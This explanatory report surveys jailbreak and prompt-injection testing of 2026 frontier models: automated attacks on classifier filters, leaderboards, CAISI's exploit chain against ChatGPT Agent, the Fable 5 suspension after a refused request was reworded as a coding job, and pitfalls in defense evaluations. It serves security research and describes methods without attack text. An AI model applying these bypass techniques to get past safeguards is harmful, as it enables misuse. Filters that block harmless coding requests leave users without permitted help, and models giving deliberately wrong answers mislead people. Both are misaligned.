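The score is the share of expected technical details that appear in an answer, not the share of questions on which the attack worked. The score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0% without the attack and averaged 25.5% with it. Adding basic prompting raised the average to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program. It also knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had worked against these classifiers.

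The low cost is misleading because it excludes staff time. UK AISI spent months on research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with UK AISI's help. The attack also targeted only the filters. UK AISI used a human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals, although it says such jailbreaks are much easier to find than a way past the filters.

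The number of queries is a bigger obstacle for a real attacker than the price. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take more than seven days. Many would also trigger the filter, which could get a real attacker's accounts banned, whereas UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. As an invented example, if the filter flagged a quarter of the queries and the company closed an account after 50 flags, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts.

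UK AISI therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many messages instead of judging each message by itself. A stronger filter might only make the search for an attack longer, whereas thousands of similar blocked messages are easy to notice. Attackers could spread the work over many accounts, so a company would need to link those accounts. It would also have to act before the attack was finished, because a finished attack works on new questions and someone who obtained a copy could use it with only a few messages.

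UK AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, withheld part of the method and released no attack text. Both companies then added measures against this attack, so the scores in the table describe earlier versions of their systems. Outsiders can't check how much the new measures help.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A customer can't use UK AISI's comparison to choose between products because it doesn't name the models, but FAR.AI's comparison does. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 against each model through the company's programming interface.

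To count as universal, an attack had to succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Since running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, each attack first had to do well on a small sample. These are the results for the week of July 13, 2026, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had tested two weeks earlier:

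| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, as were more than three in four of the expert's attacks. The expert had not tuned these attacks to any of the models, so someone who focused on Grok could probably do better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone cost about $24. This figure assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it reflects how hard an attack is to find rather than its market price.

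A newer model is not always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none for biology.

The evidence against Grok and Gemini is strong. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human judgments on 600 answers, and the graders had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. However, the ranking used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would share first place. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies also report how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

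Anthropic, one of the companies FAR.AI ranks, has thanked FAR.AI for attacking versions of its classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have had a chance to prepare for some of FAR.AI's methods, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### Why a model with no known jailbreak may still have one

FAR.AI's attacks are a static set, though Timm and colleagues built the combinations themselves. They deliberately left out attacks that learn from the target, such as the Institute's automated attack. They say such attacks work especially well on the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. UK AISI's red team adapts its attacks to each system, so it could find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol without contradicting FAR.AI's result.

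Even among static attacks, FAR.AI tried very few of the possible combinations. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the untested combinations could still include many universal jailbreaks.

The graders could also have undercounted successes. They missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If they missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The miss rate probably varied between attacks, since detailed answers are easier to recognize, and ten attacks did pass the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. But the errors made FAR.AI more likely to overlook a universal jailbreak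 than to report a false one.

FAR.AI's count also depends on its threshold for success. It excludes an attack that gets answers to 70% of the questions in a domain, though such an attack could be very useful to a criminal. UK AISI uses "universal" less exactly, for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test does not make a model secure. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that a person combining known tricks would struggle, but weak evidence about an attacker who can keep adapting.

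### Persistence and the search for a common scale

Cisco's tests suggest how much persistence can matter. Its researchers sent about 30,000 single prompts to 15 closed models from five companies and made nearly 7,000 attacks over several messages. Help Net Security reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with one message to 73% with several. The rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models.

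By contrast, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with one message but the lowest of all 15 models with several, at about 8%. An attacker who can send several messages can always begin with the one that works by itself, so allowing more messages should not by itself lower the rate. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the attacks or the requests, so the change between them does not measure the effect of persistence alone. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasize the alarming figures.

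Gray Swan, the security company behind the agent contest described earlier, has since launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan is developing other benchmarks with Nvidia but says it controls its own findings, and Nvidia's poor result supports that.

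Google's strong prompt-injection result is consistent with FAR.AI's finding about Gemini 3.1 Pro, because FAR.AI tested an older model and tested it for jailbreaks. The prompt-injection figure matters more to a customer who wants an agent to read email, while the jailbreak figure matters more to a government worried about weapons. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

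Testers measure robustness in hours, dollars or percentages, and no formula converts one into another. GovAI, a research organization, observes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a partial answer. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its proposal to rate each jailbreak from zero to three on four points:

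- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of misuse it covers
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The draft concerns cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it before the consultation ends on December 21, 2026. Its ratings apply to individual jailbreaks, not whole products, so they would not produce a ranking like FAR.AI's. They could still make separate reports easier to compare if people outside the companies can also assign them.

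### What privileged testers found in ChatGPT Agent

Some testers avoid many of the obstacles by working with the company. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

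CAISI first thought the flaws were useless because other protections in the product blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the complete attack worked about half the time. A team that tested only the software or only the language model could easily have missed this attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but its team attacked the released version. Skill seems to have mattered more than special permission, so a criminal group with the same mix of expertise might have found the same attack.

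UK AISI had much deeper access when it tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 onward. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and the private reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also disabled account bans and, on request, switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could tell which layer had stopped an attack.

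VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent. The Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by retraining classifiers, changing how it enforced its policies and fixing the product's configuration. The configuration errors may have been the most dangerous for the public, since they let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Someone could have discovered one by accident, without knowing how to fool a classifier.

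Most of the other findings would have been harder for a customer to reproduce. OpenAI says that by the end, a universal attack on the complete system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags along the way, which would probably have led to a ban. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, though it presents the conclusion as the Institute's view too.

Ordinary users can break the weaker products without any of this access. Some of the techniques that worked on Grok 4.5 take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It is harder to judge whether ordinary users could break the better-defended products. Members of the public beat Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, but under easier conditions than in normal use, where the company also monitors accounts. UK AISI faced no threat of bans in 2025 or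 2026, so its results provide little direct evidence of how many attackers that monitoring would stop.

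## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its AI model Claude Fable 5 worldwide for almost three weeks because of a finding by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to make the model identify security flaws in software after it had refused a direct request to do so. The US government imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and the suspension followed. Anthropic had never claimed that such a bypass was impossible, so the dispute was about how much this one mattered.

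### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. When Fable 5's filters flag a request as risky, they send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

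Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It defined a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put total testing at "thousands of hours", including work by the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff. The statement omitted the launch announcement's qualification that UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

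By the rule of thumb for unclaimed prizes, 1,000 hours without a success suggests that finding a universal jailbreak takes more than about 330 hours on average. One person working full-time would take roughly two months to put in 330 hours, which a criminal group could manage.

One of Anthropic's partners also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But this test used a static set of openly harmful requests, while the Amazon researchers used a request that looked harmless and took several steps.

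### From the bypass to the suspension

Amazon's report is not public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then reworded the request as an ordinary programming job and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. The attack apparently required only the ability to send prompts. Neither its cost nor its success rate is public.

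Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down, and it received no details of the threat.

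The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user that night. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

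Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have avoided the suspension. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in a post that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to the Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic complained in its statement that the government gave it only verbal evidence. Both sides could be right, since Anthropic may have known what Amazon had found without knowing why officials thought it so dangerous.

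Amazon has said little beyond telling Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon has conflicting interests, since it sells its own AI models but, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic.

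### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

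Moussouris largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report, and that the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders need AI to answer. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She says Anthropic does not pay her, though it chose her. In *Feds freaked over Fable 5* (2026), she says she was the only outside expert to read the report, so the independent assessment of the main evidence depends on one person.

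The comparison is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report would have been little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the result depends on the code the researchers chose. If the flaws were easy to find, a far more capable model could do no better than any other competent model. The same rewording might have produced something more serious with harder code. Anthropic could check this by trying the bypass on Fable 5 with code containing flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. Its announcement describes only the comparison on the flaws in the report.

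The government seems to have worried more about the model behind the filters than about the particular flaws. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than a large gap in a weaker model's. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the gap having given access to the dangerous abilities, and the government has published no evidence that it did. The Executive Brief also relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. The basis for that suspicion is unknown, so it adds little to the government's case.

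### Narrow and universal breaks in practice

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Someone who gets one through has bypassed the filter but obtained nothing that Anthropic considers dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

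After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the filters should stop:

| Category | Examples | Should the filters block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Yes |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Yes |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find | Often, as a precaution |
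| Benign | Repairing simple or already identified flaws | No |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the bottom two rows, which supports Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. The exploit is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, yet by its own account Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Weaker models could write the same code, which makes it less dangerous but doesn't move exploit writing into the safety margin. If Anthropic had published the list before release, outsiders could have judged the bypass against it without relying on a classification made afterward.

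The bypass did not refute the launch claim. Nobody has shown it working on ransomware, malware or the other prohibited uses, so it was not universal by any of Anthropic's definitions. The thousands of hours of testing were also mostly irrelevant to the bypass, because Anthropic cited them as evidence about universal jailbreaks and said that narrower ones would exist.

A narrow jailbreak may matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. Sharma and colleagues assume a novice attacker when they argue for focusing on universal jailbreaks. But a skilled hacker may need help with only one step, and a single unknown flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organizations. The lack of a universal jailbreak is therefore less reassuring for Fable 5's cyber safeguards than for its biological ones.

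Other claims to have broken Fable 5 have less evidence to support them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after launch, a hacker claimed a jailbreak that Anthropic said was not real. Without confirmation from someone who has tested the method, the claim is not evidence either way. As of June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

### The repair

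Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the other cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

This new figure is self-reported and covers one known attack. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials, how much it varied the wording or whether anyone tried to get around the new classifier. As with Meta SecAlign, a defense that stops nearly every attempt at a fixed attack may stop almost none of the attacks adapted to it. An attacker can also repeat the known attack. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though so many blocked requests might trigger Anthropic's monitoring.

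The fix also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users were already complaining at launch, when all the filters together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The bypass presented a security task as an ordinary repair, so a filter that blocks it would likely catch ordinary repairs too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later retraining of the biology classifier to accept more harmless requests, but does not cover the cyber filters.

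CAISI, the government's AI testing center, carried out the main outside check. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had signed the suspension order, so it had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. But the public learned of the verdict from Anthropic, which gave no figures. The verdict also applied equally to the old safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed, so it does not show how much the repair helped. FAR.AI's tests in mid-July, after the repair, found no universal jailbreak but did not measure resistance to narrow ones.

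### A shared scale for severity

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. On June 30, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points on the same four criteria that the Frontier Model Forum's draft uses: capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. Anthropic measures capability gain against existing tools, including other AI models.

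The total points set a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique had uncovered a critical unknown flaw in widely used software. This partly addresses the worry about narrow jailbreaks.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

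On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and press reports have since made it widely known. Anyone who thinks the government was right would have to dispute Anthropic's assessment of the capability gain, which testers can measure by giving the same code to other models. That would be better than arguing over whether something counts as a jailbreak. The security researcher Chema Alonso makes a similar point in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), observing that many papers measure a jailbreak's impact only by running it on lists of forbidden prompts.

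A score still reflects only what the tester demonstrated. If someone tries a powerful technique on easy code, its measured capability gain will be zero, and a better test could raise the score later. A low rating is therefore only a lower bound on severity. The baseline also rises as companies release stronger models, so the same output counts as a smaller gain even if it does as much damage.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale on which its most damaging incident would score zero. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, though it says its knowledge of the details is very limited. It also describes the draft as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. Amazon's part in drafting the scale is somewhat reassuring because its researchers found the bypass. Scores would be more convincing if people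 outside the companies assigned them and published the comparison with other tools.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its earlier bounty, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, was mainly for universal jailbreaks, which Amazon's finding was not. The new program gives researchers a clearer way to report narrow findings, and Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic reviews the submissions itself, so a researcher who disagrees with its judgment of severity will still need evidence that other people can check.

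## Warning signs in a defender's own evaluation

When builders report that an attack failed against their defense, the defense may be strong or the attack may have been weak. Their own results often give clues, because a working attack can't produce certain patterns. A reader can look for some of these patterns in a paper's tables and for others by running the builders' code on a few images. These checks are fairly precise for image classifiers and less precise for language models.

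### Results that a working attack can't produce

Most of the tests rest on one piece of logic. Let $R(A)$ be the accuracy that remains after the best attack in a set $A$. If a second set contains every attack in the first, and perhaps others too, then

$$A_1 \subseteq A_2 \;\Rightarrow\; R(A_2) \le R(A_1).$$

An attacker who has the model's weights can still use every black-box attack, and one who is allowed to change each pixel a lot can also change it a little. If a paper reports higher accuracy against an attacker with more access or a larger allowed change, the attack it used for that case was flawed.

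Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of masked gradients in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist in 2019. These are the main tests:

| What the tester runs | Sound result | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with no limit on the size of the change | The classifier gets every picture wrong | The attack misses pictures that certainly exist |
| The same attack with larger and larger limits | Accuracy keeps falling | The search gets stuck |
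| Twice as many steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The first attack stopped too early |
| One large step against many small ones | Many small steps do more damage | The longer search gets stuck on the way |
| A black-box attack against a white-box one | The white-box attack does more damage | The defense is probably masking its gradients |
| 100,000 or more random changes to a picture | They find nothing that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack needs improving |

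The unlimited attack is the easiest to interpret. It can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. A large finite limit also works as a test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.5 are enough to turn any picture solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guessing on gray squares. If a paper still reports 40% accuracy at that size on a ten-class task, where guessing would give about 10%, the attack is faulty.

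Defenders can test whether an attack has converged by doubling its number of steps. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so defenders can't justify a short attack by citing an attacker's limited computing power.

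Readers should compare black-box and white-box attacks image by image, since a white-box attack can do better on average and still fail on images where the black-box attack succeeds. This test can miss gradient masking in defenses that use randomness, because black-box attacks did badly against them as of 2019. For these defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers and attacking again. If the attack fails even then, it probably isn't working properly.

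A bad result in any of these tests means the reported accuracy is unsupported. It does not show that the defense is weak, because a better attack might also fail.

The checklist also covers the choice of attacks and comparisons. Builders who trained their defense on one attack should test it with a different one. Running several nearly identical gradient attacks adds little to running one. Builders who invent a new attack should show that it can break a model already known to be weak. They should also remove the parts of the defense that are supposed to provide security and attack what is left. If it still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack. If an older defense claimed 99% robustness and outsiders have since cut that figure to 80%, builders should compare their own defense with the 80%.

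Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defenses would pass them all. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did hold up, even though it does not satisfy every item.

### Indicators that a program can compute

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of advice into six automatic measurements. Two of them use ten pictures and run before the attack begins. One checks that a usable gradient exists. The other compares the loss at a picture with the loss at 100 random points extremely close to it. If the loss differs by 10% or more on average, the gradient is too erratic to follow.

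After the attack, three more indicators look for different faults:

- The search was unfinished, meaning that the last ten steps still contributed at least 1% of its total progress.
- The attack fooled the classifier along the way but returned a later picture that did not.
- The attack fooled a simplified copy of the system but not the defense itself.

The last indicator is the unlimited attack, again on ten pictures.

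The second fault on the list is a programming mistake. Many attack programs return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used attack libraries at the time. It affected 23% of the images in the original test of the k-Winners-Take-All defense.

They tried the indicators on seven defenses, using 100 test pictures for each:

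| Defense | What the indicators found in the original test | Original accuracy | After fixing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient; unlimited attack failed | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic loss; discarded successes; unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Erratic loss; discarded successes; unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
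| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | No usable gradient; attack fooled only the simplified copy | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 75% | 3% |

None of the indicators raised an alarm for an ordinary network, whose accuracy under attack fell to 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still raised alarms after the fixes, which suggested that the measured accuracy of 9% was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a version of that defense to nearly zero with a manually designed attack.

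### One evaluation, checked step by step

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* combines several detectors of adversarial images. Pintor and colleagues repeated the paper's test on one of them, which used 50 steps of projected gradient descent and left accuracy at 77%.

The two checks before the attack found no problem, since the gradient existed and the loss was stable. After the attack, the search was still unfinished on 74% of the pictures. When Pintor and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change, the attack still failed on eight out of ten pictures. Before anyone had designed a new attack, a reader could already have known from these results that the 77% figure was unsupported.

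The results also suggested the cause. The gradients were very small, and this version of the attack did not rescale them, so each step barely changed the picture. When Pintor and colleagues restored the rescaling and doubled the steps to 100, accuracy fell to 1%.

A standard second attack could have given false reassurance. AutoAttack's search with the ratio loss failed on seven of ten pictures even without a size limit, so it was faulty too. With the limit, it left 68%, roughly in line with the builders' figure, while the search with the cross-entropy loss left 3%. All these figures apply to a single detector, not to the full combination.

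### Signs in language-model evaluations

Attacks on language models usually have no size limit, so an evaluator can't test an attack by removing the limit. The closest equivalent is to run the attack on the same model without its defense. If it fails there, its failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defense works.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train a model to behave the same way whether or not a tool's output contains planted instructions. On InjecAgent, a fixed set of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, attacks never succeeded against their defended version of Gemma, but they succeeded only 1.0% and 0.4% of the time, in the set's two settings, against Gemma without any defense. That left little room for the defense to improve the result. AgentDojo is more informative, because the defense lowered the attack success rate there from 39.5% to 1.0%.

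Reused prompt lists are often a weak test of a new defense, since people collected the prompts because they worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues criticize several evaluations, including xAI's model card for Grok 4, for relying on such lists. They also claim that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break, but their own AgentDojo results don't support this. The two defenses with a 0% rate under the fixed attack, PIGuard and MELON, also had the lowest rates under the adaptive attack, at 71% and 89%. A low attack success rate on a fixed list may therefore help show which defense is better, but it is very weak evidence of how well either would withstand a determined attacker.

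Some builders run an attack that searches for new prompts, but they take it unchanged from an earlier paper. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. Readers can check whether the builders explain how they adapted the attack to the defense, and especially whether they included the defense in the attack's score. Zhan and colleagues roughly tripled their attack's success rate against a filter by including the filter in the score.

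Too small a query budget is a problem like too few attack steps, and it shows up in a plot of attack success against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the attempts run out, as it was in the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, the final success rate mostly reflects the budget.

Training and testing on the same attacks is harder to spot because the two sets may have different names. RPO, for example, optimizes its protective text on existing attacks. Readers should check whether the test attacks come from the same collection or program as the training examples. Dhouib and colleagues do reasonably well here, since their model wrote its own training attacks and they tested it on attacks written by other people.

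It is a warning sign if a defense relies on attackers not knowing how it works. MELON, for example, partly failed once the attacker knew. A related problem is an adaptive test that outsiders can't inspect. JBShield reports such a test without code or a detailed description.

Finally, a low attack success rate means little without a measure of ordinary usefulness, because an agent that stops acting can't be hijacked. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, the filter PromptGuard 2 reduced the attack success rate on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked tasks that the agent still completed for its user also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. They also trained another model, Nemotron, with SecAlign++, the method behind Meta SecAlign. Doubling the training reduced the attack success rate from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

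### Errors by automated judges

Most tests of jailbreaks use a judge, a program that decides whether each answer is harmful enough to count as a success. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority human verdicts on 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained for the purpose, and the other three were general language models told to grade the answers.

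Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Recall is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and precision is the share of its reported successes that are real. Together they determine how far the reported rate is from the truth:

$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{real successes}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The trained classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. The language models had good precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. The worst would report about seven successes for every 100 real ones. A defense could therefore appear to stop nearly every attack only because its builders chose that model as the judge. Precision also depends on how common real successes are, so these ratios would change on another set of answers.

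Changes in the style of answers can also mislead a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that when only the style changed, a judge missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers. This is a particular problem for defenses that retrain a model, because retraining may change how the model writes. The measured attack success rate could then fall without the answers becoming any safer.

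Eiras and colleagues also deliberately altered harmful answers so that some judges classified them all as safe. Gao's trained classifier mostly withstood superficial changes of this kind. But an attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts in which it had confidently and correctly labeled an answer harmful.

Errors in the other direction make attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack which generates many candidates can accumulate false successes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50 as harmful, an attack that makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one false success. Some models also respond to forbidden requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong, which can fool a judge.

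Builders of a defense benefit when the judge misses successful attacks, so readers of a defense paper should look first for the judge's recall, ideally measured against human labels of the defended model's answers under attack. Attackers benefit when the judge counts failed attacks as successes, so readers of an attack paper should look for its precision. Tests like AgentDojo avoid much of this problem because a program can check whether the agent sent the money or deleted the file.

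### An attack that got no signal

Dhouib and colleagues claim robustness only against static attacks, which they define as those chosen without reference to the defended model. They also ran an adaptive attack, PISmith, a black-box program that uses the reward from each attempt to improve its injections. For most combinations of model and defense, every attempt earned zero reward, so the rewards gave no indication of which failures had come closest to working.

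They left the failed runs out of their results, though they could easily have presented them as an adaptive attack success rate of zero. They wrote that such a failure "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and called the question open. This was the right decision because the program, like a gradient attack with no gradient, had nothing to guide it.

A more finely graded reward, like the one in the search by Nasr and colleagues, might have helped, but Dhouib and colleagues considered changes to PISmith outside the scope of their paper. Nobody has reported a working adaptive attack on the defense, so the most serious warning sign remains. In their own comparison, the defense let through 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks, almost the same as the 1.1% for Gemma trained with SecAlign++. Such results don't rule out a successful adaptive attack, since one defeated Meta SecAlign even though it also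 did well on a fixed list of attacks.

The restriction to static attacks appears in the threat model section and an appendix, but not in the abstract. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think the claim is broader than it is.

### How well the signs predict a break

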